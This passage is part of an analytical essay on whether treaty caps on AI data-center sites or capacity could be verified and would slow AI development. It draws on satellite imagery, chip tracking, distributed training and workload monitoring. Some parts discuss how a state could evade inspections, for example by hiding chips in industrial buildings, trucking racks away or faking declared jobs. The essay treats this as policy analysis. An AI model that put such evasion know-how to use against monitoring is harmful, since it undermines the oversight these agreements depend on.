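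Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If a site were estimated from images to hold 500,000 H100-equivalents, the limit in the illustrative cap, the real figure could be from about 360,000 to 700,000, so an owner could exceed the cap by a third without the images proving it.

That range holds only if the analysts know which chips are inside. Often they have to infer the type from records of who bought what and when, and the type makes a large difference to the estimate. The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates for the five largest sites and two Chinese ones, including the figures in its *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The last column is computing capacity divided by power.

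| Data center | Chip owner or operator | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
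| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

The two Chinese sites, Horinger and Zhangbei, have nearly the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip. If Zhangbei had chips as efficient as those at Abilene, the same power would support about 209,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000, and the cooling equipment outside might look no different. Counting fans gives a fair estimate of a site's power, but establishing its computing capacity would require inspections or reliable purchase records.

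The number of sites depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, so some of its entries could count as two or more sites under a cap that defined each site as a circle 3 km across.

### What an image leaves out

AI data centers are harder to recognize than ABM radars were, because ordinary data centers also have large halls, generators and substations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, similarly argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from images.

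More recent evidence is somewhat better, because newer AI chips need so much cooling for the floor space they occupy. At Horinger, analysts could see that two of the three construction zones had enough cooling for AI chips and the third did not. But Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, and one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips use more power. A government trying to hide AI chips might still choose it, or spread AI racks thinly through a large ordinary data center so that the cooling looked normal. Bitcoin mines can be mistaken for AI data centers, since they give off plenty of heat but contain no AI chips.

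Images also can't show what the chips are computing, or for whom. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. These gaps would matter a great deal for a rule about who may train what, but less for a site cap that counts every installed AI chip.

Such a cap would still be harder to enforce than the treaty's rule on launchers, because location alone would not prove a violation. A building outside the ten permitted data-center sites would be illegal only if it held more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, so an accuser would have to know what was inside.

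### How small a hidden site could be

Most of the features that reveal a large data center disappear as it gets smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) roughly estimated the sizes at which this happens, assuming, for simplicity, one kilowatt per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
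| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits inside a 12-meter container |

Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It detected every one in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This was a single open-source study with very few small sites, and an intelligence agency might do better. But 10 megawatts is close to the power needed to run 10,000 H100-equivalents, the illustrative cap's threshold, and that power requirement is falling as chips become more efficient. At Abilene's ratio, that many need only about 8 megawatts of IT power.

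AI data centers are also far easier to confuse with other buildings than the nine large Soviet radars were. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. It is feasible to watch a thousand sites, since SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* describes weekly satellite images of 886 campuses, taken for commercial customers. Watching 30,000 would produce many false alarms, because most of them look like ordinary commercial buildings.

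All of this assumes that no government is trying to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out," although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site of 100,000 would be ten times the illustrative threshold, so the cap would fail before sites became too large to hide.

The estimate addresses size but gives no time limit. How long the site would have to stay hidden depends on what its owner wanted to use it for. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could perform hundreds of times as many operations as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for a training run. Its owner might therefore need to keep the site secret for only a few months after switching it on.

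### Hiding under water

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a data center could be hidden on the seabed. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Existing submarine cables carry more power than that, and seawater would cool the site. Once it was running, heat sensors would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but it would be hard to show what had made the sounds they picked up.

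Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 of them would have one every half hour:

3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

Many common repairs involve someone unplugging a part or cleaning a fiber. Nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule, so an owner would need a large supply of spare equipment already in place. Microsoft's full-scale experimental capsule spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, but it drew only 0.24 megawatts and contained no AI chips of this kind.

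Building an underwater site would also attract attention. Making the pressure hulls takes the same skill as making those of full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheater would more likely go underground or hide the chips in an industrial building. Workers could reach the machines there, and a factory that already used a lot of electricity would help explain the chips' power use and heat. Bitcoin mines would also make good cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

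### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Governments would record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared site. They could also use customs data and watch purchases of cooling and power equipment.

If tracking worked perfectly from the day an agreement began, only chips made earlier could be missing. That is still a lot of chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, either, so some of the traced chips could also be in undeclared places. And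 a cheater would need very few of them:

10,000 ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 0.05 percent

One chip in two thousand would be enough to fill an illegal site if the chips were about as fast as an H100. Supply records would have to be extremely accurate to reveal a gap that small. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a count for China but can only express hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

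Analysts could also search electricity records, because a data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But foreign analysts would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. A large country's grid can also easily supply a hidden site. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 gigawatts is about 2.5 percent of China's generating capacity, so a 200-megawatt site would account for less than 0.02 percent.

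Inspectors could answer questions that satellites and records leave open. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that they would have to search declared data centers as well, because an owner could hide extra chips in a secret room or omit them from the inventory of an ordinary server hall. Comparing the building with its design plans would help inspectors find secret rooms.

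Undeclared sites are harder to inspect because AI chips, unlike large radars, can be moved. At 72 chips to a rack, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in fewer than 140 racks, which would take up about 70 square meters of floor. A government that expected inspectors within a week could probably truck the racks away before they arrived. The inspectors would find no chips, only cooling equipment that suggested a data center, and the two governments would have a dispute like the one over Gomel.

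A country hiding a data center may find it harder to keep people quiet than to conceal the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement and includes whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among its six main ways of checking compliance. These three methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so small sites are again easier to hide. Thousands of construction workers know about a gigawatt campus, while a few dozen trusted employees might be enough to run a converted warehouse.

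Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. Their *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, even under pessimistic assumptions, though some would require major investment. This is most plausible for data centers that are already known. Koopmanschap and Barten also think governments could monitor known sites and track new chips, but they think finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail.

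Scher and colleagues discuss a compromise that would suit these limits. Governments could declare and centralize all data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later as intelligence agencies improved. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests made a similar concession by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. However, going in stages would give the owners of smaller sites time to hide their chips.

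### How much warning construction gives

Data centers take less time to build than large radars did. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) found that build times across 138 American projects had shortened by five months.

| Project | Time | Measured from and to |
|---|---|---|
| ABM radar (1987 estimate) | At least 3 to 5 years | Start of construction to operation |
| Large American AI campuses | 1 to 3.6 years | Start of construction to one gigawatt |
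| Typical large data center | 18 to 30 months | Concept to commissioning |
| First building at Horinger | 20 months | Clearing the land to operation |
| Colossus, in a former factory | 122 days | Start of work on site to operation |

The range for large campuses comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and includes projections for unfinished sites. Some of these campuses began operating long before they reached a gigawatt, so the warning before first use was shorter than the table suggests.

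Analysts would still get useful warning of a new campus on empty land. Free low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and can show cleared ground. If analysts needed six months to notice a project like Horinger and work out what it was, they would have 14 months left. They would learn less toward the end, because much of the remaining work happens indoors. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is late.

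Converting an existing building could remove the warning. BOND, an investment firm, reports that xAI built Colossus in an old Electrolux factory in Memphis in 122 days, after others had told the company to expect 24 months. With the same six-month delay, analysts would have noticed it two months after it opened. Colossus was not a secret project, and it needed a new substation and many gas turbines, all visible from the air. But an ordinary data center already has a substation, generators and cooling, so there might be little to see outside while AI chips were moved in. The work might take about as long as fitting out a new shell, perhaps three to five months.

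### Is there anything like the radar?

The power supply, the chips or the factories that make the chips could reveal a data center early, as large radars did for an ABM system.

Electric power looks like a promising way to find data centers. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that building the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average wait for power is four years. Substations and high-voltage lines are also easy to see. For a new gigawatt campus, the power supply may well be the earliest reliable sign.

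Much of the four years is spent waiting in a queue, and a government that wanted a site badly enough could move it to the front. Companies already get around the wait with gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. A hidden site could also take over the power supply of a closed factory or share one with a working factory. There was no similar second-hand market for large radars. Power is therefore a good warning sign for the largest new sites but a poor one for sites near the threshold of a cap, which need only about as much electricity as a medium-sized factory.

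The chips are essential, but they are small and easy to store. A government with a secret stockpile could install them in months. In this way, they are more like the interceptors limited by the ABM Treaty.

Chip factories resemble the ABM Treaty's radars more closely than data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. They think a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and smuggling it is a poor substitute for making it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 percent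 as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

But a radar had to be part of the defense it served, whereas a chip factory can be on another continent and may have made a site's chips years earlier. Governments could watch the factories to learn how fast the other side's supply of chips could grow, and closing one would slow that growth. But they would not learn where the other side was putting the chips it already had. Some 20 million chips exist, so a government could fill a secret site even if no more were made.

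## Would capping sites limit AI development?

Even if each government could find all of the other's large data centers, limiting their number would restrain AI less than the same kind of limit restrained missile defense. A Sprint battery protected the ground within about 40 km, so defending ten scattered cities took at least ten batteries. One data center in Texas can serve users in all ten cities and in other countries, so a second site adds computing power without extending the area served.

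A trained model is also easy to copy, because it is a file. A model made up of a trillion numbers stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Interceptors could protect a city only while they stood in their launchers with a working radar, so dismantling a prohibited site removed the threat. Closing a prohibited data center after it had trained a model would achieve much less, because the model could run elsewhere.

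Running copies of a model takes chips, so a country's total stock of chips limits how much AI work it can do at once. That total may be worth limiting, but it depends very little on how many sites the chips are spread across.

### How small a site can train a leading model

Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That rate already accounts for utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice.

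number of chips = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

power = 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

These inputs fit an H100 and are fairly cautious. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, about twice its 16-bit speed. The example therefore assumes 40 percent utilization at 16 bits, or 20 percent at 8 bits. A developer who reached 40 percent utilization at 8 bits would need only 16,000 chips. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. At the estimated efficiency of Stargate Abilene, equipment equal to 32,000 H100s would draw about 26 megawatts.

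A run of this size is enough to train some of the best models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan could use the company's own figures, which outsiders had usually overestimated.

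The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asked what the news meant for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. The table includes two of Nesov's guesses and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch lists as the largest known training run.

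| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 161,000 | 225 MW |
| Anthropic's next larger model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 482,000 | 675 MW |

A cap on gigawatt sites would not cover any of the four runs. Under the Continuations blog's proposal, a company could carry out any of them at an undeclared site. A single gigawatt site could carry out 22 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

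The illustrative cap's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is better, because a facility would need three times that many to finish the run in 90 days. But an owner willing to accept a slower run could use a facility with 9,999 H100s, which the cap would not count, and finish in about 290 days. Four such facilities working together would finish in about 72 days.

### Growth inside the permitted sites

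The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a cap limited only the number of sites, all of those chips could still be installed at the permitted sites, and the main difficulty would be supplying each site with enough electricity.

Capping each site's capacity would close this gap, and the cap could be strict. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2026, or at least 10 gigawatts together. Even if their chips were no more efficient than H100s, 10 gigawatts would power the equivalent of about 7 million H100s. The illustrative cap allows the United States 5 million H100-equivalents across its ten sites, so these two companies alone could exceed the national limit.

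A fixed ceiling also gets tighter over time. If a country's computing would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, a ceiling at today's level would leave it with 40 percent of its uncapped amount after one year and 16 percent after two.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to keep accounts of their chips:

chips at the start + chips made or imported = chips installed + chips stored + chips exported + chips destroyed

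If the right side is smaller than the left, some chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk always has some measurement error. The first term is the weak point, since nobody has a complete list of existing chips.

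### Training across several sites

Companies can split a training run across several sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples and combine their corrections after every step, so they all continue with the same model. Each step takes seconds, and a long-distance link may be too slow to keep up. With methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes.

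The time lost to communication depends on how often the sites merge:

share of time lost = exchange time ÷ (exchange time + working time between exchanges)

Suppose several sites train a model with 400 billion parameters and merge their copies by sending each parameter as 8 bits. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, each transfer takes 32 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites merge after every step, they spend 76 percent of their time waiting for transfers. Merging only after every 100 steps cuts that to 3 percent.

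Real runs have had losses of roughly this size. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion numbers, on machines on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing when the machines were spread around the world, and 96 percent when they were all in the United States. Covenant-72B, which its developers trained over ordinary internet connections and described in 2026, has 72 billion numbers and learned from about 1.1 trillion word fragments. The usual estimate is six operations for each number and each fragment:

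6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about a two-hundredth of 10^26, so volunteers on the internet are still far from the frontier. Large companies have much better links. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so they could work on the same jobs.

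Merging copies of a model that have trained separately can also lower its quality. Google researchers led by Zachary Charles reported in 2025 that this effect shrank as models grew, in tests of models with up to 10 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the largest models.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes. Separate machines can generate the attempts with little communication between them. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way, using machines around the world.

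The four facilities left uncounted under a site cap could therefore be hundreds of kilometers apart. If they lost 10 percent of their time to communication, they would finish the 10^26-operation run in 80 days instead of 72.

Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a ceiling on all of a country's chips would still work, even though a limit on the number of its large sites would not. Baker and colleagues include large scattered collections of chips among the things governments would have to rule out. The ceiling would be harder to enforce if the run crossed borders. If three companies in three countries each contributed 11,000 chips, someone would have to notice that the three jobs were one run and decide which country's limit it counted against.

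### Better algorithms

At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 32,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 a year from now, 3,600 after two years and 1,200 after three. By then the training run would need less than 2 megawatts.

Governments could lower the threshold at the same rate. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 1,100 after two years and 14 after six. That is below even the 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and far too low to work with a limit of ten sites.

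Even without this trend, the amount of computing is an uncertain guide to a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes figures Kaplan published for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, an improvement that came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measured loss on different data and tested the models under different settings.

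Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan thinks one drawback of limiting loss is that developers could respond by doing more reinforcement learning. A cap on computing would at least cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers could still get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, but that also takes computing.

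backslashN's worry was about a proposal called Plan A, which would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster large enough to use them. If small unmonitored clusters are enough, publishing the advances helps cheaters.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. If they appear only in runs of 10^27 operations, a 10^26-operation run is not yet a problem, and a cap could delay them by a couple of years, until better algorithms made them possible with less computing. This is reasonable, but negotiators would have to choose a threshold without knowing where the danger begins.

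### Why a cap might still bite

The best argument for a cap is that companies need far more computing than their largest training runs use. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 32,000 H100-equivalents in the example would be 1 to 3 percent of that, and their 45 megawatts would be less than 1 percent of the power capacity OpenAI or Anthropic may have by the end of 2026.

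Much of the rest goes to running experiments and serving customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve its users, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

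Training AI models and serving customers compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. A company under a tight cap would have to run fewer experiments or turn customers away, and losing customers would leave it with less money for research.

How much would fewer experiments slow it down? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

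software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If research computing falls by half and labor stays the same, progress falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent of its former speed. A company would need 76 percent more labor to make up the difference. AI can provide some of that labor, but it also runs on chips, so under a cap it would compete for them with the experiments it helps design.

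The exponents are guesses, and the evidence about what drives progress is mixed. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it tentatively attributed 80 percent of it to help from AI.

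Tadepalli thinks AI's share of the speed-up is below half. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing for experiments, and that extra computing would account for some of the speed-up. This strengthens the case for rules that limit research computing. Even if METR's estimate is right, a ceiling would have some effect because the AI assistants need chips, but the effect would be harder to predict.

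A tight capacity cap would therefore probably slow AI companies considerably. It would be less effective at slowing a government that cared only about one model, because that government could move chips from customers and most experiments to a single training run. One full site under the illustrative cap could complete about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, slightly more than the largest run in the table. This weakness is serious because site caps appeal mainly to people who worry about rival states.

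### Civilian use

A ceiling on all AI chips would also affect hospitals, weather services and ordinary businesses. They have a large stake in it because, as Epoch AI points out, frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing. If the laboratories could outbid other users for chips, they could keep growing under a national ceiling by taking computing from everyone else.

A government could limit what the chips do rather than how many there are, restricting only large training runs and leaving civilian uses alone. Inspectors would then have to monitor the jobs the chips are running.

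Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The chips could keep secure records of their own activity. Devices attached to the network could copy the data that passes between chips, and power meters could show how hard the chips were working. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared job on a small cluster that both sides trusted and check whether the results match.

Inspectors would then check whether the declared jobs accounted for all the computing a site could have done. At a full site, a secret 90-day run of 10^26 operations would use only 6.4 percent of the capacity, so inspectors could miss it if their estimate of utilization was off by that much.

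An owner could also invent a job to explain the missing computing. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching this. If 6.4 percent of the declared work was fake and they repeated 50 randomly chosen pieces, the chance of picking at least one fake piece would be:

1 − (1 − 0.064)^50 ≈ 96 percent

This assumes that repeating a fake piece always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. They think owners could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress. Some of the equipment also does not exist yet. The arithmetic is encouraging, but no government could rely on workload monitoring today.

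Inspectors would also need to work quickly. American officials had at least four years to argue about the radar near Krasnoyarsk, but inspectors who took 60 days to recognize a prohibited 90-day training run would have only 30 days to stop it before the owner could copy the finished model.

### What inspectors would learn

Each of these remedies requires more access than counting sites does, and stricter caps require inspectors to see more. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers this a central difficulty, arguing in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the checks that reassure a rival also reveal secrets to it.

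| What the agreement limits | What inspectors need to know | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Locations | Little that satellites don't already show |
| Capacity of sites | Number and type of chips | How much computing the state could mobilize, and where its bottlenecks are |
| Training runs | What the chips are doing | How a laboratory trains its models, and which sites do military work |

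Even summary data can reveal sensitive information. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could store the data and analyze it again later with better AI.

Daley describes how these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may not help, because it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

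Governments had trouble agreeing on numbers in arms control long before AI. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist's calculation.

AI companies already guard this kind of information closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing among different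 uses and says it plans to give several outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR and Anthropic are both American, and METR had the company's permission, so a Chinese inspector could expect much more resistance.

Daley's partial remedy is "filterability," which means designing each check to show whether a side is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected side could also see what data the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

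In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union mostly avoided having to reveal secrets by limiting things they could see from orbit. Governments could check a cap on very large data centers the same way, and it would be easy to accept because it would expose few secrets. But the leading training runs fit in much smaller sites, so such a cap would do little to restrain them.

### Whether rivals would want a cap

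A cap on computing would need cooperation from the American and Chinese governments, other countries that host chips or cloud services, and private companies. Cloud companies own nearly all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. A rule about sites would therefore apply mainly to cloud companies, while a rule about training would apply to the AI developers that rent from them. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies would also have to help, and all of these parties have secrets to protect.

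The 1972 limit on missile defense sites preserved a rough balance that the United States and the Soviet Union could both accept, but the United States and China have no agreed balance in AI that a cap on data-center sites could preserve.

Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a lead to last, because each then has reason to want early warning of what the other is doing. If the leader believes its lead could become permanent and decisive, it has little reason to take part, since even a warning system would weaken its advantage and a cap would weaken it further.

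Some Americans already think a cap would help China. An analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

If algorithms keep improving at their current rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present models in about two years. The leader would have better models by then, so it might keep its lead indefinitely. But it could not count on keeping any particular ability to itself, and if an ability were dangerous enough, the leader might prefer that neither side develop it.

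A leader might also accept limits because it feared what its rivals would do without them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that states that see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme action to stop it, even if the threat is not real. They suggest that the United States could lower this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A cap could be part of showing this, but to be convincing it would have to limit something that mattered, and rivals would need enough access to confirm that the United States was keeping to it.
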